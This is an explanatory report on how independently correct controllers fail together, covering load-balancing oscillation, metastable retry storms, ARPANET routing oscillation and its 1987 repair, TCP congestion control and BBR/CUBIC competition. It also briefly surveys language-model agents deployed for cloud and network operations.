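# Instabilities when many autonomous agents manage the same infrastructure

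## How controllers that each work correctly can fail together

Computer networks, cloud services and data centres depend on many separate programs that constantly adjust them. One spreads incoming requests over the available servers, another switches servers on and off, and others choose which cables carry which traffic. Often different teams or companies wrote them. Even when every program follows its rule correctly, given the information it has, the shared system can swing back and forth, lock up or stop doing useful work. Engineers have documented such failures since the 1970s, including traffic that swung between two links of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet.

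An agent is a program that observes a system, chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out without a person approving each one. Both a ten-line script and a language model with permission to restart servers can meet this definition.

### Two agents and two servers

Suppose two servers, A and B, share 100 jobs. Agent 1 places 50 of the jobs and agent 2 places the other 50. The agents were written by two teams who didn't know of each other's work but chose the same sensible rule. Once a minute, each agent reads how many jobs each server had at the end of the previous minute and moves half the difference from the fuller server to the emptier one. Server B has just come back from a repair, so all 100 jobs are on A.

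With agent 2 switched off, the rule works perfectly. Agent 1 reads a difference of 100, moves its 50 jobs to B, reads 50 and 50 a minute later, and from then on leaves everything where it is. With both agents running, this happens:

| Minute | Reading (A / B) | Agent 1 moves | Agent 2 moves | Result (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 50 to B | 50 to B | 0 / 100 |
| 2 | 0 / 100 | 50 to A | 50 to A | 100 / 0 |
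| 3 | 100 / 0 | 50 to B | 50 to B | 0 / 100 |
| 4 | 0 / 100 | 50 to A | 50 to A | 100 / 0 |
| 5 | 100 / 0 | 50 to B | 50 to B | 0 / 100 |

The swing never stops. One server is always full and the other always empty.

Each agent runs a control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring the system, deciding and acting. The problem comes from delay, the time between a measurement and the action based on it. An old reading did no harm while agent 1 ran alone, because nothing else was moving jobs. Once agent 2 is running, the reading is wrong by the time agent 1's jobs arrive. If agent 2 waited for agent 1 to finish and then took a new reading, it would find 50 and 50 and do nothing. But real controllers are mostly asynchronous, which means they act without a shared clock or order of turns. If both agents act on the same old reading, the result is the same whichever moves first.

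The other ingredient is gain, meaning how strongly a controller reacts to a given change in what it measures. In the example the gain is one half: half a job moved for every job of difference. Every move changes the difference by two, since one server loses a job and the other gains it. So if *n* agents each have gain *g*, a difference of *D* becomes

*D* × (1 − 2*gn*)

one minute later. For one agent with a gain of one half the factor is 0, and the imbalance vanishes at once. For two agents it is −1, so the imbalance keeps its size and changes sides, as in the table. If both teams had chosen a gain of 0.4, the factor would be −0.6, and the load on A would run 100, 20, 68, 39, 56 and so on toward 50. Three agents with a gain of one half give −2, and then even a small imbalance doubles every minute until the agents run out of jobs to move. The swings die away only while *gn* stays below 1.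 A safe gain therefore depends on how many other agents there are, and none of the programmers has that number.

The even split is an equilibrium, a state in which no controller, following its own rule, would change its action. If the split starts at 50 and 50, neither agent acts. If it starts at 51 and 49, each agent moves one job, making the split 49 and 51, and then each moves it back. The system does not converge, which would mean reaching an equilibrium and staying there from any starting state. Proving that a good state exists therefore does not prove that the agents will reach it.

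### The forms that failure takes

Repeated swinging between states without settling is oscillation. The same two servers can illustrate most of the other forms.

In a deadlock, each party holds something that another needs and waits for something that another holds. Suppose an agent must reserve both servers, A and B, before it moves a job. If agent 1 reserves A and waits for B while agent 2 has reserved B and waits for A, the jobs never move. The standard fix is to make every agent reserve A before B, but both teams must agree on that rule.

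In a cascade, a failure spreads because each part's reaction overloads or disables the next part. If server A fails and the agents move its jobs to server B, B may fail too, and the jobs of both then fall on the next server. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) counts 141 Amazon cloud services through which the October 2025 outage spread.

Congestion collapse is a state in which a system is fully busy but completes almost no useful work. It often appears together with metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated the standard example, a retry storm. Their server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A second program resends any request that goes unanswered for four steps. The system recovers from a mild surge in demand,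 but a stronger one builds a queue so long that answers come too late. Copies of the waiting requests then join the queue, and the server spends its capacity on copies of requests it has already answered. The backlog keeps growing even after demand falls back to 30. In a similar simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load fell.

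Such failures are rare, but they account for a fair share of the outages that make the news. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes to them at least four of fifteen major outages at Amazon's cloud in a decade. Operators usually respond by turning customers away until the queue clears. Farahbakhsh and colleagues think this treats the symptom. In their model, the retry storm also ends if the server keeps a separate queue for first-time requests and serves those first, or if the retrying program waits longer after each failed attempt. Both changes work by altering the order or timing of actions that were each reasonable, without adding capacity or turning anyone away.

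### What independent design adds

Unlike the two agents in the example, separately designed controllers usually have different goals and speeds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues recount an incident that began when an air-conditioning failure overheated a machine. A thermal manager put the machine to sleep to protect the hardware. A load balancer, designed to spread work evenly, treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which heated it again. The two programs affected each other through temperature, which designers of load balancers rarely include in their models.

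A second incident, at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, arose because a cluster manager could put servers to sleep faster than it could wake them. The manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and when a heartbeat failed to arrive, the manager put that server to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones were so busy that they missed heartbeats, and the manager removed these working servers before their replacements had started. The replacements then joined an even smaller group, became overloaded and missed heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept oscillating after the crashed machines had recovered, and the cause was not apparent in the code of either component.

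Farahbakhsh and colleagues derive a theorem from cases like these. It covers components that each settle down in a well-behaved environment, and that can settle together if their neighbours have settled. If a group of such components fails to settle even though its outside environment is well-behaved, the group must contain a closed loop in which each component has some action that can push the next one away from its good state, or at least keep it from getting closer. They call any such failure "metastable", including oscillation, which is broader than the usual sense. A system that contains such a loop can still run well for years if the timing is favourable.

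Designers can check the theorem's condition pair by pair, and the repaired cluster manager shows the timing required. It delays every sleep command by more than the wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. The repaired manager provably recovers from any temporary round of crashes, under the simplifying assumption that overload ends the instant enough servers are active. But the check needs someone who can list all the components and every way one affects another. When separate companies supply the controllers, there may be no such person, and no shared plan for which controllers should react first, which should wait, or how much they should all lower their gain when another is added.

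### Written controllers and learned agents

The two-server calculation relied only on the controller's written rule. When a programmer has written a controller's rule, an engineer with the source code can find its gain and calculate, before anyone switches it on, how many copies can manage the servers without causing instability.

A learned agent gets its behaviour from training rather than from written rules. One kind is a reinforcement-learning policy, trained by trial and error against a numerical score to do a particular task, such as deciding how fast to send data. The other kind is a language model that works through software tools. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a model trained for one optimisation task and an agent that combines perception, reasoning, planning and outside tools.

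Engineers can test a policy of the first kind by feeding it thousands of situations and recording how strongly it reacts. This shows them how the policy behaves in those situations, but does not give them a number like *g* that they can rely on in others. Language models add a further difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva (2025), in an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrast this with older autonomous systems, which were relatively predictable because their rules were known. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes language-model agents that run part of Microsoft's cloud network and calls their randomness "fundamentally at odds with the determinism required for safety-critical operations".

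Microsoft presents the same flexibility as a selling point in the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent. A script runs the same action regardless of context, whereas the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another. That is probably better for a single fault. In the two-server example, however, the gain would change from minute to minute, for reasons the formula does not include.

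Written controllers can also be hard to predict. The gaming platform's were ordinary code, yet reading each part did not reveal how the whole would behave. Learned agents, meanwhile, usually work inside written limits that are knowable in advance. Microsoft's agent never runs a delete command. Malik's system caps how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once. A rate-of-change limit similarly caps how far a controller may move a setting in one step or in a given time. If each agent in the example could move at most five jobs a minute, the worst lasting swing would shrink from 100 jobs to ten. Even with this limit, if learned agents replaced the written rule, nobody could calculate whether or where the load would settle.

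### Where agents run infrastructure in 2026

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) points out that network operators already work largely in a loop: they gather evidence, form a hypothesis about the fault, propose a change and validate it. Companies have put language-model agents at several points in that loop.

The most common task for these agents is incident response, which means finding and fixing faults in a running service. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,300 instances of Azure SRE Agent across its own services and that they had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents. An instance is an agent in the strict sense only in autonomous mode, where it changes the infrastructure and reports the change afterwards. In review mode, a person approves each change first. New incident response plans default to autonomous mode, although Microsoft recommends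 review mode for incidents in production. Amazon's counterpart, AWS Ops Agent, is not an agent in the strict sense, because it proposes an exact operation and, according to AWS, runs nothing until a person approves.

Cloud configuration means creating, resizing and connecting rented computing resources. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways an agent can do this: a programming library, typed commands, files that describe the desired state, and the provider's web portal. Azure SRE Agent uses typed commands. It can change anything its permissions cover, apart from a few blocked categories such as deletions and access to stored credentials.

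Deutsche Telekom has run an agent called RAN Guardian on its German mobile network since November 2025. It watches mobile sites during large events and adjusts them when traffic peaks. In its first month it triggered more than 100 corrective actions on its own at Christmas markets, according to the company's announcement, Geelen's *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience with Agentic AI* (2026). Baidu, the Chinese internet company, uses language-model agents to diagnose faults on millions of optical links between its machines, but people review the critical operations (Su, Zhang and colleagues, *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management*, 2026).

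These operators mostly describe one system, under one owner, with a coordinator that hands out the work. Malik reports that the agents on Microsoft's network resolve over 90 per cent of well-understood incidents without a person. Incidents that involve both the network and the computers attached to it remain an open problem, he writes, because they require coordination between independent autonomous systems. Customers can already create that situation by having two suppliers' systems diagnose the same workload, because Amazon's agent has investigated faults in Azure workloads since its AWS launch in March 2026. For now, a person must approve the Amazon agent's proposals before they are carried out.

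How do systems with several independent controllers fail in practice, when the numbers are less simple than 50 and 50? Which safeguards that engineers have proved for hand-written controllers still hold for learned ones?

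## ARPANET routing, 1979 to 1987: traffic that swung between two links

The ARPANET moved data in packets, small blocks that each carried their destination in a header. At every site, a computer called a node read the header and chose which link to send the packet down. Each node measured its own links and picked its own paths without a central planner or a person's approval, so each was an agent. Unlike the thermal manager and the load balancer, the nodes all ran the same program, but they still made the network unstable. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that operated the network, wrote the program.

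### Routes that followed the delay

BBN's original 1969 routing program rated each link by the length of its queue at a single instant. That number changed so fast that routes oscillated and some packets travelled in loops. In May 1979 BBN installed a replacement that used averages. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes the replacement in detail.

Every node timed each packet it forwarded, including queueing, processing, transmission and travel along the line. Every ten seconds it averaged these delays for each outgoing link and broadcast the new average to the whole network if it differed enough from the last one reported. It sent a report at least every 50 seconds even without such a change. Each node kept a map of all the links, and when a report arrived it immediately recalculated the path with the smallest total delay to each destination. It then sent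 all its packets for a given destination along that one path.

The ten-second interval was a compromise. In *ARPANET Routing Algorithm Improvements* (October 1978), McQuillan, Rosen and colleagues compared intervals from 2 to 96 seconds on the live network. At 2 seconds the nodes reported many meaningless changes, and at 96 they detected real ones too late. The team added that these measurements might not hold once the new program controlled the traffic.

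Other networks simply gave each link a fixed cost and ignored congestion, so their routes could not swing with the traffic. But Rosen (1981) objected in *Issues in Internetting Part 4* that such a network keeps sending packets into its congested areas, which spreads the congestion further.

### Two regions and two links

In Khanna and Zinky's example, two identical links, A and B, connect two regions of a network. Suppose each link can carry 100 packets a second and the regions exchange 120. Both links would have spare capacity if each carried 60. But most routes happen to use A, so a queue builds up there, and A's reported delay is long while B's is short. Every node calculates that B is on the shortest path and sends its packets that way. At the next report, B has the longer delay, and the traffic moves back to A.

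At any moment, one link receives 20 packets a second more than it can carry while the other is almost idle. Half the capacity between the regions is always wasted, and the traffic keeps swinging between the links until its volume falls.

The same program worked well when traffic was light. Only the queueing part of the delay depends on how busy a link is, and light traffic causes little queueing, so a delay measured before the nodes changed their routes was still roughly right afterwards. Under heavy traffic, queueing made up much of the delay, so rerouting made the measurement wrong.

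Khanna and Zinky blame three features of the scheme. One is that the range of possible link costs was too wide. In a network where all links ran at 56 kilobits per second (kb/s), a heavily loaded link could have 20 times the cost of a lightly loaded one. In a network with mixed speeds, a loaded 9.6 kb/s link could have 127 times the cost of a lightly loaded 56 kb/s link, so a detour over 127 links could in principle be chosen over a single direct link. When a link's cost is that high, every source stops using it, including those that have no good alternative.

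There was also no limit on how much a link's cost could change between consecutive reports, so a link could go from best to worst in one step.

Finally, all the nodes reacted at once. Nobody had designed them to do so, but each routing report reached them all at nearly the same time, and they gave it priority over other work. Packets usually crossed the network in much less than a second, while new reports came tens of seconds apart.

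Besides leaving capacity idle, the oscillation caused large swings in delay. These triggered more delay reports, which used link bandwidth, and each report made every node recalculate its paths. Some traffic alternated between a short route and a needlessly long one.

### Bertsekas's warning

BBN knew of the danger before it installed the program. Bertsekas (1979), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked with BBN's designers in the summer of 1978, analysed what happens when nodes choose shortest paths using link lengths that depend on the traffic the nodes send.

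One of his examples is a ring of 16 nodes in which all traffic goes to node 16. Nodes 1 to 7, on one side, each send one unit, and so do nodes 9 to 15 on the other. Node 8 sits opposite the destination. A link's length is simply the traffic it has just carried. If node 8 sends nothing, an even split of seven and seven repeats forever. If it sends any tiny amount ε, the traffic goes like this:

| | Clockwise | Counterclockwise |
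|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 7 + ε |
| After update 1 | 8 + ε | 6 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 12 + ε |
| After update 3 | 14 + ε | 0 |
| After update 4 | 0 | 14 + ε |

From then on, all the traffic changes direction at every update, because each node compares the old lengths of its two routes around the ring and ignores the traffic its neighbours are about to move. Bertsekas proved that on any ring with such lengths, the system ends up alternating between these two worst patterns unless the first routing reproduces itself.

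The remedy he examined most closely was a bias, a constant added to the length of every link so that even an idle link has some length. To find how large it must be, he replaced the separate nodes with a continuous ring of senders. At equilibrium, the traffic divides at a point from which both ways round the ring are equally long. Suppose the dividing point shifts a small distance *x* from there. If *r* is the traffic that enters per unit of distance near that point, an amount *rx* now goes the wrong way, which lengthens the links on the side it joins and shortens those on the side it leaves. The two ways round then differ in length by *rxS*, where *S* is the increase in length per extra unit of traffic, summed around the whole ring.

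The senders then shift the dividing point until the gap closes. Links near that point carry almost no traffic, so their length is just the bias *b*, and each unit of distance closes the gap by 2*b*. The new dividing point therefore lies at

−*x* × *rS* / 2*b*

from the equilibrium. The minus sign means that it has overshot to the other side. The swings shrink only if *b* is larger than *rS*/2, a condition that plays the same part as *gn* < 1 did for the two servers.

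Since *r* grows with the traffic, so does the bias the network needs. If delay rises in proportion to traffic, doubling the traffic doubles the bias needed, and if delay rises more steeply, the bias needed more than doubles. McQuillan and colleagues concluded that any fixed bias fails above some level of traffic. But a very large bias makes all links look about equally long, so the nodes stop avoiding congestion.

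Bertsekas also found two ways to damp the swings with smaller drawbacks. If nodes average each link's length over the present routing and *n* earlier ones, the bias required near equilibrium falls by a factor of *n* + 1, although too much averaging makes the network take longer to settle. It also helps if nodes send their reports at different times. However, he constructed a network more complicated than a ring, with only two nodes and three links, that has no equilibrium for some traffic and some values of the bias.

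Early experiments with the new program looked stable, which Bertsekas attributed largely to the averaging already in it. Traffic between nodes then grew from 140 kb/s in June 1985 to 230 kb/s in March 1986, according to a note by BBN's Jeff Mayersohn that Perry passed on to other network engineers in *Congestion in the Arpanet* (1986). When links were saturated, Mayersohn wrote, routing became "a bit too dynamic, trying to find excess capacity which does not exist". He suggested making the three cross-country paths look equally long to the program if further statistics confirmed the oscillation.

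### The repair of July 1987

BBN's eventual repair changed only the metric that a node reported for each link. Nodes still reacted simultaneously, because staggering their reactions would have required redesigning how the network forwarded packets. A packet's header held its destination but not its route, so nodes with different information about the network could pass a packet around in a loop.

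Costs were now counted in hops, one hop being the cost of an idle link. For an ordinary 56 kb/s land link that was 30 units. The new calculation ran as follows:

1. The node converts the ten-second delay into an estimate of how busy the link is, as a share of its capacity.
2. It averages that estimate, half and half, with the previous average. A link that jumps from 40 to 100 per cent busy registers as 70 per cent, then 85, then 92.5.
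3. It turns the average into a cost. The cost stays at 30 until the link is half busy and then rises in a straight line.
4. It lets the cost move by only a little more than half a hop from the last report. A link needs about four reports to climb from its lowest cost to its highest. The node also ignores changes of less than nearly half a hop.
5. It caps the cost at 90 units. At its worst, a link looks like two extra hops. Among equal links, a packet therefore goes at most two hops out of its way for each busy link it avoids, and a route of two links can give way to one of six at most.

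A link that had just come into service started at its highest cost, which then fell report by report, so the link drew in traffic gradually. The old program would have sent it a large amount at once. BBN also set different cost limits for links of different speeds, so a full 9.6 kb/s link could now have at most about seven times the cost of an idle 56 kb/s link, instead of 127 times.

The fourth step limits the rate of change. After its October 2025 outage, Amazon planned a similar limit on how much capacity a load balancer may remove.

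To choose sensible numbers, BBN needed to know how the network responded to a given link cost. Khanna and Zinky took the ARPANET's map and peak-hour traffic from July 1987, raised the cost of one link at a time while holding every other link at one hop, and averaged the results over all the links. At a cost of four hops, the average link lost over 90 per cent of its traffic.

A link might be 75 per cent full when routers count it as one hop. At that load, the old metric raised the count to four hops, which drove away over 90 per cent of the traffic and left the link less than 8 per cent full. The low load then made the link attractive to every router again. The new metric raises the count only to two hops, so under 30 per cent of the traffic leaves and the link stays more than half full.

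### Two curves that cross

Khanna and Zinky explain the difference with two curves. The first slopes down and shows how much traffic a link attracts at each cost. The second slopes up and shows what cost the metric assigns to each level of traffic. The curves cross at the equilibrium, where the cost attracts exactly the traffic that produces that cost.

Whether the traffic gets there depends on how steep the curves are. Suppose that one extra percentage point of traffic raises the cost by *a* hops, and that one extra hop of cost drives away *c* points of traffic. An excess of one point then becomes a shortfall of *ac* points after the next report and an excess of (*ac*)² points after the one following. The swings die away if *ac* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

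Real curves bend, so *ac* varies along them. On a heavily loaded link with the old metric, traffic settled at the crossing if it started close by, but if it started further away, it swung ever more widely until the link alternated between overloaded and idle. The equilibrium was therefore stable against small disturbances but not larger ones. A link returning to service could cause a large enough disturbance, because it suddenly drew traffic away from its neighbours, so BBN decided to bring new links into use gradually.

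The new metric has a flatter curve, which lowers *a*. It also moves the crossing, so a busy link keeps more of its traffic. But the network can still respond abruptly, because when several paths are equally long, a tiny change in cost can move all the traffic that could take any of them. BBN's remedy was to let a cost rise by one unit more than it could fall, so each swing raised the cost slightly. The costs of equally busy links then gradually diverged, and fewer paths were exactly tied. Khanna and Zinky report that the repaired routing usually converges but may keep oscillating around its equilibrium, within bounds set by the half-hop limit. Learning rules for choosing among shared routes can overshoot in the same way if they respond too steeply to the latest delay.

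### What changed on the network

Khanna and Zinky compared peak hours before and after the repair:

| | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between nodes (kb/s) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip delay (ms) | 635 | 339 |
| Routing updates per link per second | 2.04 | 1.74 |
| Average path taken (hops) | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Shortest possible path (hops) | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Delay fell by nearly half although traffic rose by 13 per cent. The paper attributes some of the gain to shorter journeys, as the shortest possible path for the average message was 18 per cent shorter in August, but most of it to steadier routes and better sharing of the load. Packets also kept closer to their shortest paths, taking 1.14 times the minimum number of hops instead of 1.24.

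Their paper does not mention another change that summer. A new 112 kb/s cross-country link between MIT and the research institute SRI in California came into service just before the repair, according to Mankin and Gross (1987), in *Proceedings of the July 27-29, 1987 Internet Engineering Task Force*. Mayersohn's 1986 note reported modelling by Peg Primak for BBN, which had predicted that a link between those two sites would reduce the load on the busiest link from over 70 per cent to 58. The table measures the combined effect of the two changes, and probably overstates the benefit of the repair. The same is true of the halving in peak round-trip times that BBN reported in November, according to Mankin and Gross (1988), in *Proceedings of the November 2-4, 1987 Internet Engineering Task Force*. Even the drop in routing updates is ambiguous, because the new program ignored small changes that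 the old one might have reported.

An accident after the repair provides somewhat better evidence. A single fibre failure in Oakland cut two major ARPANET links for six hours, along with seven on MILNET, the military network that had split off from the ARPANET. Mankin and Gross note only a small rise in congestion. This is consistent with traffic spreading over the remaining links, but nobody had run the same test on the old metric with the new cross-country link in place.

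The repair had limits that tuning could not remove. Each node still sent all its traffic for a destination along one path, so the network could divide the load only by moving whole routes. This works best with many small flows, but Mayersohn's colleague Marianne Gardner had found that 100 pairs of computers accounted for about 60 per cent of the ARPANET's traffic. Khanna and Zinky thought that a network dominated by a few large flows would need an algorithm that could use several paths at once.

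The half-hop limit also depended on BBN's knowledge and control of the whole network. BBN had the map, the traffic figures and the source code for every node, so it could work out how strongly the network would react to a change in link cost. It could then install the same limits on every node, and it did so on MILNET as well.

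## The internet's congestion collapse of 1986 and the rule that ended it

BBN could repair the ARPANET's routing because it controlled every node. The internet, which by 1986 connected the ARPANET to many other networks, had no such operator. Each computer set its own sending rate, using whatever software its owner had installed. In October 1986 the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) calls this the first of a series of congestion collapses. Jacobson, who worked at the laboratory, investigated with Mike Karels and found that the sending software was misbehaving and also needed better tuning.

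### Copies that filled the network

The software followed the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a set of rules for moving data reliably across networks that sometimes lose it. The sender splits the data into packets, and the receiver returns an acknowledgement when they arrive. If no acknowledgement comes back before a timer runs out, the sender resends the packet. The window is the limit on how much unacknowledged data may be in transit. Packets pass between networks through gateways, now called routers. A gateway queues packets that arrive faster than the next link can carry them, and discards packets when its memory is full.

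Nearly three years before the collapse, *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984) described how this arrangement could fail. Nagle worked at Ford Aerospace, whose private network had links ranging from 1,200 to 10 million bits a second and ran close to its limits at busy times. The ARPANET had enough spare capacity that most of its users didn't notice the problem.

In Nagle's account, a sudden load, such as a large file transfer, lengthens the queues. If the round-trip time rises faster than the senders can update their estimates of it, their timers expire while packets are still queued, and they resend packets that the network has not lost. These copies join the same queues and delay everything behind them, so more timers expire. Eventually the gateways run out of memory and discard packets, which the senders must also resend. Each packet now crosses the network several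 times, and throughput falls to a small fraction of normal.

The retry storm that Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated works the same way, and it too outlasts its trigger. Nagle's team deliberately pushed Ford's network into congestion collapse and found that it stayed there. Nagle warned that adding memory to the gateways would make things worse, because round trips would grow even longer before any gateway discarded a packet, and an even larger share of the traffic would be copies.

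Ford prevented the collapse by having each gateway warn senders once about half the gateway's memory was full. A Ford computer that received a warning slowed down by sending new data only once all its earlier data had been acknowledged, and it did this until ten acknowledgements had come in. This worked because Ford had written or heavily modified the software on all its computers. On the ARPANET, Nagle repeatedly saw a few badly behaved machines block everybody else's traffic, and all he could do was write privately to their administrators. He argued that future gateways should be able to defend themselves.

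### Jacobson's repairs

Jacobson began with the principle that once a connection is running steadily, a new packet should enter the network only when an old one leaves. He called this conservation of packets. A sender can time its new packets by the acknowledgements it receives, because they return no faster than the slowest link on the path delivers packets. He then looked for where TCP broke the principle.

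At the start of a transfer, before any acknowledgements had arrived, the old software sent a whole window at once. A computer on a fast local network could send eight packets to a 56 kb/s ARPANET link at 200 times the speed the link could handle. In one test transfer, the connection used only 35 per cent of the available capacity and sent some of the data five times. Jacobson's "slow-start" sends one packet first and enlarges the window by one packet for every acknowledgement. The window therefore doubles with each round trip, but the sender never exceeds twice the rate the path can carry.

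The retransmission timer was another problem. The TCP standard suggested waiting twice the average round-trip time before resending a packet. Jacobson calculated that this was adequate only up to about 30 per cent load, whereas round-trip times could vary by a factor of sixteen on a network at 75 per cent. Above 30 per cent, senders responded to a rise in load by resending packets that were merely late, which Jacobson called "the network equivalent of pouring gasoline on a fire". His timer also measures how much the round-trip time varies, and waits longer when the variation is large. If a packet needs resending more than once, the wait grows exponentially.

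With a reliable timer, a timeout almost always meant that a packet was lost. On most paths, damage in transit accounted for less than one per cent of packets, so a loss usually meant a full queue somewhere. Every existing gateway was therefore already signalling congestion, and nobody had to modify it. Jacobson's senders respond to the signal as follows:

- When a packet is lost, the sender halves its window.
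- Otherwise, it enlarges the window by one packet per round trip.

Engineers call this additive increase and multiplicative decrease. The cut has to be proportional because queues in a congested network grow exponentially, and senders must slow down at least as quickly. Jacobson described his argument for a cut of one half as "handwaving" and thought an increase of one packet was almost certainly too large.

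He tested the rule with four simultaneous file transfers between the laboratory and the Berkeley campus, over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second. He chose the window sizes to provoke congestion.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 11,000 | 8,281 |
| Of these, resent packets | 4,000 | 89 |
| Speeds of the four transfers (kilobytes per second) | 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 | 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 |
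| Capacity left for useful data | about 75% | nearly all |

With the rule, the total rate oscillated for about 20 seconds, less and less widely, and then stayed close to the link's capacity.

### Why the shares even out

Jacobson had copied the increase and decrease policy from Jain, after hearing him present it. Chiu and Jain (1989) published the argument that it leads to equal shares from any starting point. Suppose two flows, each a stream of packets from one sender, share a link with a capacity of 100. Both grow by equal amounts until the link is full, and then both halve:

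| | Flow 1 | Flow 2 | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Both add 10 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Both add 25 | 65 | 35 | 100 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 50 | 15 |
| Both add 25 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 100 | 15 |

Adding the same amount to both flows leaves the gap between them unchanged, but halving both flows halves the gap. After ten halvings, a gap of 60 shrinks to less than 0.06.

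If the increase were multiplicative too, the flows would go from 40 and 10 back to 80 and 20, and the first would always have four times the second's share. Jacobson also objected to a multiplicative increase because senders would overshoot badly, since a network is easy to saturate and slow to drain. The reverse combination, growing by a percentage and shrinking by a fixed amount, is even worse because it makes the shares more unequal. From 80 and 20, subtracting 10 from each gives 70 and 10, and growth of 25 per cent then gives 87.5 and 12.5.

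The rule also avoids a difficulty from the two-server example, where the safe gain depended on the number of agents. When every sender halves its traffic, the total halves, however many senders there are. Their increases add up, so more senders overshoot further, but each can still make a large enough cut without a count of the others.

The senders' shares converge, but their total keeps climbing to the limit and dropping back. Much of this swing takes place in the gateway's queue, which can keep the link busy while the senders slow down.

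Chiu and Jain's proof assumes that all senders follow the same rule, receive the same one-bit signal showing whether the link is overloaded, and act at the same time. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (2009), a set of course notes on their paper, cautions that real senders are often not synchronised. Senders on the internet also don't share a signal, since a full queue may discard one flow's packet and keep another's.

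In Jacobson's own test, all four senders used the new rule, yet two were almost twice as fast as the others. The slower two were sending to computers with older software, which acknowledged packets in batches. Each batch released a burst of new packets, and bursts were more likely to overflow the queue.

In *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022), Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan reproduced this with modern software. They ran two flows, one with a receiver that acknowledged every packet and the other with a receiver that acknowledged only every fourth. The first flow ended up 2.7 times as fast as the second with Reno, a descendant of Jacobson's algorithm, and 3.2 times as fast with CUBIC, a later algorithm that is the default in Linux. The imbalance is limited because the faster flow must eventually fill the queue, lose a packet and cut its window, which gives the slower one time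 to grow. Uneven feedback and timing therefore seem to weaken Chiu and Jain's result but not overturn it.

### Two written rules on one link

Dropping the assumption of a common rule does more damage. CUBIC, like Reno, slows down when a packet is lost. It cuts its window by 30 per cent, then grows it back along a curve that is flat near the window size at which the loss occurred. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, is designed to avoid filling the queue. It continually estimates the capacity available to it and the round-trip time of an empty path, and multiplies them to find how much data the path can hold. The first version, BBRv1, allows up to twice that amount in transit. If ten seconds pass without a new minimum round-trip time, BBR almost stops sending for 200 milliseconds so that the queue can drain, and measures again.

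*A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) explains why these two algorithms can oscillate when they share a link. BBR periodically pauses to let the queue empty so that it can measure the round-trip time without queueing delay. CUBIC keeps sending during the pause. If CUBIC's window is large, the queue does not empty and BBR overestimates the round-trip time, by 34 per cent in one test. For the next ten seconds BBR therefore puts too much data in transit, which causes losses and makes CUBIC shrink its window. At the next pause CUBIC's window is small, so the queue empties, and BBR measures correctly and puts less data in transit. CUBIC's window then grows until the queue again fails to empty during a pause.

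The causes resemble those on the ARPANET. BBR acts for ten seconds on a measurement that its own traffic has made obsolete, and it reacts too sharply to that measurement. Scherrer and colleagues proved that the oscillation occurs under a certain condition, which they found practical networks often meet. Fast links, long distances and large queues make the oscillation more likely. In their tests with ten flows on a link, the rates oscillated when one to five of the flows used BBR, and the link's capacity was also divided most unfairly in those cases.

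One attempted fix averaged BBR's round-trip estimate over several pauses, much as BBN had averaged its measure of how busy a link was. The swings became smaller but did not stop, and BBR became slow to detect a change of path, which is a problem on mobile networks. Google's own revisions, BBRv2 in 2019 and BBRv3 in 2023, stop the oscillation by capping data in transit more tightly, so that an error in the round-trip estimate has less effect on the sending rate. In these tests, however, BBRv2 usually got less than its fair share of bandwidth, and BBRv3 got more.

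Stability and fairness are separate achievements, then, and the second depends heavily on the network. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, measured how much of a link each version took from a single CUBIC flow:

| | Small queue | Large queue |
|---|---|---|
| BBRv1 | more than its fair share | less |
| BBRv2 | less | less |
| BBRv3 | about its fair share | less |

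Other researchers had found BBRv3 to be less fair than BBRv1 in small queues. Sarpkaya and colleagues suspect their results differ because the earlier tests used a round trip of 100 milliseconds, while theirs used about 30 or 40. CUBIC takes much longer to recover from a loss when the round trip is long, which gives BBRv3 time to take over the bandwidth.

BBRv1 also cannot detect how many other flows it is competing with. Sarpkaya and colleagues tested a model of its behavior and found it accurate against a single competitor. In that model, one BBRv1 flow takes roughly five-eighths of a link whose queue can hold four times as much data as the path. It takes the same share whether it competes with one CUBIC flow or sixteen, although a fair share against sixteen would be one-seventeenth.

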